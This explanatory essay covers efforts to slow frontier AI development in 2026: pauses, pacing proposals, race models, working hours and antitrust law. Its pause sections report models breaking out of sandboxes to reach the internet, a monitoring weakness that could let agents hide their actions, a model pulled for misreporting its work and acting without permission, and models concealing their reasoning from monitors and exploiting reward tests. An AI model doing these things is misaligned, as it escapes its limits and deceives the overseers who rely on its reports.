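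About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. He concludes that even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

An invented example shows how the case for waiting weakens over time. Suppose the danger starts at 20% and each year of research removes a fifth of what remains. The first year cuts the danger by 4 percentage points, the eighth by 0.84 and the ninth by 0.67. Waiting is worthwhile for eight years if each year's reduction must exceed the yearly death rate, and for 17 years if it must exceed the 0.1% risk to civilisation. If the danger starts at only 1%, the first year removes 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to justify any delay on the death-rate measure.

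Carlsmith favours at least a few years of delay, and possibly many more, if the world could start and stop it sensibly. He warns other supporters of delay against demanding near-proof of safety before development resumes, because other risks continue in the meantime. Weighing delay against those risks requires knowing how fast safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

The extra time may also go unused, because a complete shutdown of AI development could stop the alignment research it was meant to make room for. Carlsmith therefore prefers limits that apply again at each new level of capability, with a standard to meet before moving on, over a single long pause after which the race resumes.

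For example, if a company stopped training on 100,000 processors for 11 days, it would free 26.4 million processor-hours, enough for 26 of the million-processor-hour experiments described earlier. The safety team could use that time only if it had experiments ready that the company considered safe to run.

Chip factories keep working during a pause in AI development. If a developer's computing power doubles every year, it has about 2% more after an 11-day pause, 41% more after six months and four times as much after two years. The developer could then train a much larger model immediately, which would cancel some of the time gained by pausing. A short pause hardly raises this problem, but a long one would probably need limits on chips as well. Carlsmith thinks computing power is promising to control because it comes from a very specific supply chain. Better training methods are harder to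 restrict because researchers can develop them out of sight. Rivals who did not agree to slow down could also keep advancing.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed or stopped some of their work several times in 2026. All the cases below were voluntary.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | What continued | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Some of its most advanced training | Two weeks, but longer for its largest planned run | Training outside the affected runs | Repairs to isolation, network controls and monitoring |
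| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Tests in which AI agents attacked OpenAI's defences | OpenAI had to be confident in its new safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The public release of one model | For good | Plans to train new models from the same base | Any successor needs its own approval |
| Anthropic, a recent model | Pre-training, which started late or slowed down | Anthropic gave no figure | Anthropic did not specify | More security |

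The break-in at Hugging Face led to OpenAI's first pause, which Condon (2026) dates to July in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra six days later, so the pause did not prevent the release of a new flagship model that summer.

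A smaller incident triggered the September pause. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Condon instead links the decision to incidents on US government websites, which OpenAI disclosed on 25 September, hours before it announced the pause. But OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, "11 days" after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That would put the start of the pause at about 20 September, so training had probably been stopped for several days before OpenAI announced it.

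OpenAI reported some of what its staff achieved in that time. Staff had teams of AI agents try to break out of the company's restricted test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. Staff patched the software, tightened network security and improved the systems for monitoring and shutting down models. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the work also helped people outside the company.

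These are concrete results for 11 days, but they are self-reported by OpenAI and concern containment. The company reported no progress in making its models better behaved, which usually takes longer. It also did not say how many people worked on the repairs or for how many hours. The team of 20 in the earlier illustration would work about 1,600 hours in 11 days, less than its 2,000-hour shortfall before a single launch. If the same people had to do the repairs, they may have had more unfinished tests at the end of the pause than at the start.

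OpenAI also decided when to resume training, without needing any outside body to agree. It had promised to wait until it was "confident that we have additional safeguards". Three weeks after training restarted, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI models, published new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

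OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was not one of the models in the September pause. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview and welcomes the decision. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

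The decision is good evidence that test results can stop a launch at OpenAI, even when the previous launch was less than a month earlier. It slowed development much less than it slowed releases, because the company hopes to reuse the same base model in further training.

Anthropic's delay is the least documented of the four. A spokesperson mentioned it to Axios in November as an example of holding back for safety but did not name the model. Anthropic also moved engineers to security work in August. It has not said how much either step helped.

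### Proposals for a slower pace

The July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*, by employees of AI companies, had 1,171 signatures by the end of that month. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Some of them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, have the power to slow their own companies. They say they have not done so because every company and country is under intense pressure not to act alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment urging developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

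In September, Amodei called more directly for slower improvement in what models can do, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control*, 2026). He proposed three steps: independent evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments.

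Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others. Embedded evaluators can see how capable an unreleased model is and how quickly it is improving, which companies would need to know to keep to any agreed pace, but evaluators do not slow development by themselves. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside evaluators are a limited start. The other two steps depend on rivals, who would also need a lawful way to cooperate and a way to check on each other.

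On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls the idea "an aspirational north star" and admits that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those already used in aviation and nuclear power.

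Its guidelines say that developers should, among other things, keep agents' records where nobody can alter them, attack their own systems with partly trained models, and stop training if a model recognises tests more often than a set limit. A monitoring system should alert a person on call and automatically pause the training run before it causes harm. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and leave out the use of models inside the company and by customers.

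By 18 November OpenAI had gone further, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases.

Requiring an approved safety case before training can continue could make the company wait for its safety staff, the reverse of the usual order. But idle processors are expensive, so managers may press staff to finish the case by the run's scheduled start. The requirement reduces pressure only if reviewers can reject the case without fear for their jobs.

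The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants a much longer delay. Its proposal, written by six authors including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would postpone superintelligence until 2040, Axios reported in July in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Under the proposal, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and companies in several countries would advance slowly and openly, sharing everything except the model weights. Thomas Larsen, another author, wants the change spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

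A fourteen-year delay would allow time for many experiments in sequence, but it would have to last through changes of government and growth in the number of organisations able to train powerful models. For similar reasons, Carlsmith doubts that restrictions on dangerous AI could hold for decades, although he thinks even a limited delay could help a lot. The authors know their plan is politically unlikely, but Kokotajlo told Axios it was still worth recommending "what would actually be good".

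Mowshowitz thinks models now come out too quickly. He suggests that developers could skip one and learn from it, a step a company could take almost immediately. After OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, he proposed that Anthropic release a new version of its small Haiku model but hold back anything at the level of Opus or Mythos until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic had a lead at the time, so he thought it could wait.

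Fewer releases would save safety staff a lot of work. If final tests, safeguards and a system card take a team four weeks per model, cutting releases from six to three a year would free 12 weeks for research. The developer would not have to stop training models. However, each new model would be a bigger step from the last one the public and outside evaluators had seen.

### Should the most capable models stay inside?

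In November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to stop releasing the most capable models altogether. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

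According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to the people monitoring them. Reinforcement learning also makes models better at exploiting the tests that reward them. The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not name the models or give test results, but the sources are numerous and neither company denied their account. The sources disagree about whether the problems can be fixed.

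Keeping a model internal has advantages. Criminals can't buy access to it, a rare failure doesn't repeat across millions of customers, and the company doesn't have to rush to meet a launch date. The company could still sell some of the benefits, for example by using the model to develop products for science or business.

But the model's own behaviour would remain a danger. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved an unreleased model. Outsiders would also learn less, because companies publish system cards and must send regulators many of their reports when they release a model. Some employees already fear that executives will put profit before safety, and that choice would be easier to hide if the model were never released.

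Limiting how often a developer releases models would not slow its internal progress. Suppose a developer takes two months to prepare a finished model for release and launches one every two months. The public then uses models two to four months behind the developer's best. If the developer launches one only every six months, the public is two to eight months behind, but the internal models improve as fast as before.

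Cancelling a launch might even speed up the improvement of a company's internal models. Engineers who no longer have to prepare the launch can work on the next model, and processors that would have served customers can train it. The company's agents can use the best internal model for AI research whether or not anyone else has access to it. Lower sales could eventually leave less money for training, and competitors could learn less from published models, but those effects would take much longer than the few weeks a safety team might gain.

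### Limits on what a model can do

A rule that limits internal progress has to apply to training or to the capabilities that result from it. Pachocki proposed such a rule in November. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* (Mink) reports that he had already called for coordinated limits in September because developers had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests a way to measure progress across companies.

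Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text. Researchers usually report its logarithm:

**log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct token)**

A lower score is better. OpenAI reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on its main test data. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40%. A model at about 0.76 began solving long-standing mathematical problems after an upgrade. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. Safety staff can't easily write tests in advance for abilities that nobody has predicted.

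He therefore proposes "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Reuters found that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

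A limit of this kind would apply to internal models as well as released ones. It would also last until the safety work was done, which a date can't guarantee. But the score is easy to misread. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's score. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, but one company splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their scores are 0.70 and 0.56. Companies could remove this distortion by counting characters instead of tokens, but they would still need to use the same test data.

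Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki himself lists a more serious weakness, which is that reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without improving its perplexity. A company could stop pre-training at 0.70 and still produce a far more dangerous model through reinforcement learning, so the limit would have to cover that training too.

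## Why competition makes limits costly for one developer

If only one developer adopts a limit, the limit slows only that developer, and its rivals can use the time to overtake it. How much the developer loses depends on the kind of limit.

### A two-company example

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause training while safety staff finish their work. The table gives each company an invented score that combines profit, market position and safety.

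| | B adopts the limit | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the limit | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A refuses | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B adopts the limit, A gets 3 by adopting it too and 4 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 1 by adopting and 2 by refusing. A therefore does better by refusing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both refuse and get 2, although each would get 3 if both adopted the limit. Promises alone don't help, because a company that believes its rival's promise still gains by refusing.

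Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the economists' term "prisoner's dilemma" to AI developers, who may all be safer if they slow down together but risk commercial defeat if they slow down alone.

Now suppose a company gets 2.5 instead of 4 when it refuses the limit and its rival adopts it. If B adopts, A does better by adopting too, because 3 is more than 2.5. Mutual limits are then stable, since neither company gains by abandoning them. But mutual refusal is also stable, because a company that adopts the limit alone still drops from 2 to 1.

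The outcome now depends on what the companies expect of each other. If A thinks B will adopt the limit with probability *p*, adopting gives A an average payoff of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and refusing gives it 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Adopting is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two companies that both prefer mutual limits can therefore fail to adopt them because neither is confident enough that the other will.

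### Why an hours cap may cost less than a pause

If very long hours add little output, a company gains little by refusing an hours cap when its rival adopts one, and loses little by adopting one alone. The munitions workers Pencavel studied produced hardly more in 70 hours than in 56. Suppose adopting a cap alone gives a company 1.8 instead of 1, and refusing alone gives it 2.5. The company then does better by adopting the cap if it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that its rival will do the same.

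The table compares how much time a developer would lose if it alone adopted each limit, assuming that people's work takes up half of development time and computers account for the rest.

| Limit | Extra time needed for a year's progress |
|---|---|
| Cut from 70 hours a week to 56, staff output falls 5% | 10 days |
| Cut from 70 hours a week to 56, staff output falls 20% | 46 days |
| 11-day pause in all development | 11 days |
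| Six-month pause in all development | About 180 days |

If the first row is right, a year-long cap delays a developer about as much as one 11-day pause. The second row applies if the last hours of the week are as productive as the earlier ones. Nobody has measured which row is closer to the truth for AI research, though DeepSeek may have built a competitive model without very long hours.

Managers' beliefs about long hours matter as much as the truth, because managers act on those beliefs. Sergey Brin, for instance, offered no data to support his ideal of a 60-hour week. A developer that measured its own teams' output at different weekly hours might find that a cap would reduce output less than it feared.

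AI agents reduce the delay caused by limits on people's work, but not the delay caused by a full pause. If people's work takes up only a tenth of development time, a 5% fall in their output delays development by about two days a year. A full pause also stops the agents, so each day of it delays development by a day.

### How long hours become a signal

Employees also compete with one another, which can lengthen their hours even when the company gains little from it. The classic explanation is Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976), which notes that people judge others by a few easily observed characteristics because information is hard to obtain. In its rat-race model, workers share what their group produces, and employers can't see who is most able. Able workers choose a faster pace than they would like because less able workers won't join them at that pace and share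 the proceeds.

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor applied this idea to large American law firms in *Rat Race Redux* (1996). Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote associates, the junior lawyers, who will keep working hard afterwards. They can't observe that willingness directly, so they judge it by an associate's billable hours. Associates respond by working longer than is efficient.

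An invented example shows how this could happen at an AI developer. A promotion is worth $100,000 a year, and managers want to give it to dedicated researchers but can't tell who is dedicated. Each weekly hour above 45 costs a dedicated researcher the equivalent of $2,000 a year in lost free time, and costs anyone else $5,000. The others would work up to 20 extra hours a week to win the promotion, because 20 × $5,000 is $100,000. Dedicated researchers must therefore work more than 65 hours a week to stand out. They do so because it costs them a little over $40,000, which is less than the promotion is worth.

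Managers cannot observe dedication directly, so they judge it by hours worked when deciding whom to promote. If they could observe it, they would promote the same people even if everyone worked 45 hours a week. No researcher can solve this alone, because anyone who goes home after 45 hours looks less dedicated than colleagues who stay. A cap of 55 hours for everyone would end the competition to work longer, but managers would need another way to choose whom to promote.

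Landers and her colleagues also surveyed law firms. Bleakley (1997), in *Observations*, reports that partners ranked the quality of an associate's work first in promotion decisions and willingness to work hard second. But quality is hard to compare fairly, and about a third of partners considered hours a very important sign of it. Associates thought hours mattered more than anything else for promotion. So telling staff that only quality counts may not change their hours, even if the manager means it, because staff watch whom the company promotes.

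In an unscientific online survey for ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84.2% of 2,377 law firm associates said they would accept lower pay in return for a lower billable-hour requirement. Associates who were unhappy with their hours had more reason to answer. Still, the result fits the rat-race explanation, in which people work longer than they want because asking for fewer hours would send the wrong signal.

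In *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, Barlevy and Neal (2016) argue instead that heavy workloads are auditions, because a firm learns more about a new lawyer's talent by seeing them do more work. Lawyers with about ten years' experience who leave private practice or the partnership track cut their hours considerably, even though their hourly pay often rises. This drop in hours fits the audition explanation, but it also fits a signalling explanation, because someone who has stopped competing for promotion has less reason to signal commitment.

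A company that caps hours will lose little if long hours mainly signal commitment, but if they reveal talent, it will take longer to find its best people. Some AI research reveals talent quickly, because a new training method either improves a model or doesn't. Safety testing is harder to judge, because a clean result may come from a safe model or a careless tester. Managers may therefore be more tempted to judge testers by their hours.

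A company that shortens its hours when its competitors don't may also worry about whom it will attract. Some applicants may want an easier job, while others may be excellent researchers who can't work 80-hour weeks because they have young children. Nobody knows which group would be larger at a frontier AI developer.

### OpenAI's week off

OpenAI stopped most operations for a week in 2025. Some employees had been working up to 80 hours a week, according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*, which summarises a WIRED report. Adam Goldberg, a product manager, said that OpenAI had planned the break and wanted to stop everything at once so nobody felt left out. With nearly everyone away, an employee had less to gain by working through the break.

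But Meta was trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers at the time, with some offers reportedly worth more than $100 million. It had already hired at least four who had worked on major models. An OpenAI executive warned staff that Meta knew about the break and would use it to pressure them to "make decisions fast and in isolation". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that he and other leaders were working "around the clock" to talk to people with offers, so not everyone got the break.

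The warning shows that OpenAI's managers feared a rival would exploit even one week of rest. It does not show that Meta recruited anyone because of the break, and OpenAI still went ahead with the break. The executive was worried about losing staff, not about Meta building a better model that week. A company can reduce the risk of losing staff with better pay or by staying in touch with those who have offers, without cancelling their time off.

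### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

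A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting its safety slightly, a team becomes more likely to win, and gains *s* × *e* each time it wins in place of a rival. But it also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. These effects balance when:

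**s = μ / (e × n)**

If this value is greater than 1, teams choose complete safety. The table applies the paper's formulas to a fierce race and to a milder one in which skill matters more.

| Race | Teams | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce (e = 1, μ = 2) | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Fierce (e = 1, μ = 2) | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
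| Milder (e = 0.5, μ = 5) | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Milder (e = 0.5, μ = 5) | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception in the table is the milder race in which teams know only their own capability. In that race, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

Knowing about rivals' capabilities also usually increases the danger. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. At full enmity, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't match its precautions to its lead. But when both enmity and the importance of skill are low, publishing capabilities can be safer than keeping them private.

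Frontier AI developers publish test scores and can use each other's released models, so they know much about their rivals' capabilities. They could learn more from embedded evaluators and a shared measure of progress, which several people have proposed as aids to pacing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such information is dangerous if the companies continue to race, but they acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs. They also suggest lowering enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries. That may be difficult now, since Reporter.gr, a Greek news site citing Reuters, describes deep distrust between OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

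The model exaggerates some features of real competition. It has one race, one winner and one possible disaster, while real developers sell competing AI systems side by side and launch new ones every few months. A company in second place can still earn a great deal. But a small lead could grow if the best AI system helps its owner build the next one.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a similar race in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a risk to the volunteer who chose it. The highest possible risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

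The researchers conclude that fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early habits can all lead to unsafe choices, so attitudes to risk are only part of the explanation. The participants were volunteers playing a game, not executives with billions of dollars at stake. However, they bore the risk of their own choices, whereas an AI developer can leave much of the damage to the public and so has less reason to be careful.

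### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Competition led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed the promise, citing a "collective action problem". If one company paused while others continued, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

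One executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This argument matches the reasoning in the two-company example, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling models. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

The old pledge had an escape clause in a footnote, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At first the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version it let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a new level, because reaching one could force the company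 into expensive measures or a pause.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases, both of which concern models able to speed up research dramatically. If it has a significant lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it still has that lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. This second promise resembles the best choice in the example with a payoff of 2.5, adopting the limit if the rival does.

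The word "all" makes the promise hard to trigger. A company with one rival that is 90% likely to adopt a limit can be fairly confident that the condition will be met. With five such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them adopt it is only 59%, below the two-thirds needed in the example. Anthropic can also change its promises by itself, and it had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

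Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to prefer an honest statement to a pledge that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They still worry that other companies will use it to justify weakening their own commitments. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own at relatively low cost, such as minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals. Competition is a much weaker excuse for having too few testers than for refusing a long pause.

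### Investors and the cost of falling behind

At the 100,000-processor developer in the earlier example, 11 idle days would waste about $53 million, which a company as rich as Anthropic could easily afford. The more serious risk is losing customers and investors to a rival with a better model.

Investors put pressure on both leading companies. In September 2026, as Anthropic was preparing to go public, Reporter.gr put Anthropic's possible valuation at $2 trillion. OpenAI needed money for the computing power to develop its next models. A new capability can help a company justify its next funding round, more data centres or a stock listing. A developer that falls behind may therefore lose sales and later have less money to train a competing model.

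The pressure extends beyond the companies. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could lose money for people who have never worked for a developer. American companies and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. That is a much stronger argument against a long American pause than against a cap on working hours, especially if exhausted researchers get little extra done.

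### Why some companies held back anyway

In the first version of the example, neither company adopts a limit alone. Yet OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and dropped a planned model, and Anthropic delayed work on another, without waiting for their rivals.

An incident such as the Hugging Face break-in can change the payoffs. Suppose a company that carries on unchanged afterwards loses 1.5 points, whatever its rival does, because it may suffer another break-in or lose customers. Refusing the limit then gives the company 2.5 points if its rival adopts the limit and 0.5 if its rival refuses. Adopting the limit gives it 3 and 1 in the same two cases, so it now does better by adopting whether or not its rival does.

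The risk of exposure can have a similar effect before an incident. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which two teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but a team that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing in that round. If cutting corners makes a team 50% faster, its share against a careful rival rises from 50% to 60%. Cutting corners then earns less from sales, on average, than being careful if the chance of exposure is above one in six. A large enough prize for winning the whole race could still make cutting corners worth the risk.

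A company can also lose staff by moving too fast. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's push to sell products led some of its safety researchers to leave for Anthropic. Those departures helped a direct competitor. Meta's reported offers of more than $100 million suggest how expensive it can be to replace a top researcher, though Meta was recruiting people who build models, and replacing a typical safety tester would cost far less.

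Unsafe behaviour can also make a product worse, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. A customer who pays for an AI agent to write software has reason to avoid one that falsely reports success. Customers have less reason to care about a rare danger that mostly threatens other people, so developers have less commercial incentive to prevent it.

The cases from 2026 show that a developer can bear the losses from a short pause after something has gone wrong. A six-month pause before any incident would cause far greater losses, and no frontier AI developer has yet tried one alone.

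## How rival developers could adopt the same limits

A developer that would lose customers by pausing alone might still pause if its rivals did too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts how the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called on every developer to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would.

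Companies could instead make a firm agreement on a shared limit, employees could press several companies to adopt the same one, or governments could impose one nationally or by treaty.

| Route | Who must consent | Who could check | What stops outsiders from gaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between companies | Every developer near the frontier | An auditor the companies hire | Very little, unless customers or investors avoid them |
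| Action by employees | Enough staff who are hard to replace | Unions, or the employees themselves | Very little, unless employees there join in |
| Government rules | Lawmakers | Regulators who can demand records | The rules can cover every company that sells in the country |
| International agreement | Governments of the countries with leading developers | Inspectors or a joint body | Restrictions on chips or trade |

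### When an agreement between rivals is illegal

Rival developers that agree to slow down may break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Nicholas Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has written the most detailed account of how the law applies to AI developers.

Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a court first has to establish that there was an agreement. If OpenAI pauses training because of its own test results, and Anthropic then decides to do the same, they have made separate decisions, which Section 1 does not prohibit. An understanding that each will stop if the other does would count as an agreement, even if it was unwritten.

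If there was an agreement, how courts judge it depends on its type. They normally treat agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal "per se", meaning regardless of any justification. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

A joint pause may count as restricting output because rivals would be promising to stop developing and releasing products. The companies could ask a court to apply the rule of reason instead. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the Supreme Court has made exceptions for industries that can't function without some agreement between competitors, such as sports, where teams have to agree on the rules of the game. AI developers already sell their products without a joint pause, so they would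 find it harder to argue that they need one to function.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards an AI pause, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale.

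Other lawyers are more optimistic. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe raise output. He thinks the law protects them as "ancillary restraints", limits that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks developers have hurt their case by talking about a slowdown, when they could have emphasised joint safety procedures and treated delayed releases as a side effect.

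Losing such a case could be expensive, because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal six-month pause made the service worth 10% less. The subscribers would have lost $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million. A rich developer could afford this, but the case might take years and lead to other lawsuits.

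In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for coordinated pacing and leaders of the other three publicly supported him the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

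Public support for an idea is fairly weak evidence of an agreement, especially if nobody has said which work will stop or for how long, but it can still lead to an expensive lawsuit. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, and other developers would stop work on similar models. They would resume only after investigating the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

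The scheme has four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | Why companies would pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with no commitment | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | High, and perhaps illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells all of them when a model fails | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
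| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

The mutual auditor avoids a direct contract between rivals, and objective tests leave them less room to collude. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, much as a direct agreement would. A company that is far behind could also have a reason to welcome failing a test, since its rivals would have to stop too.

The features that make a pause credible also make it easier to challenge in court. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that a credible pause needs rules for when it starts, when it ends and who decides. Felstead points out that such rules, along with checks and penalties, are good evidence of an agreement.

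### What US officials have offered

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies hold certain conversations about safety. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. No agency appears to have granted either by early December 2026.

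Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

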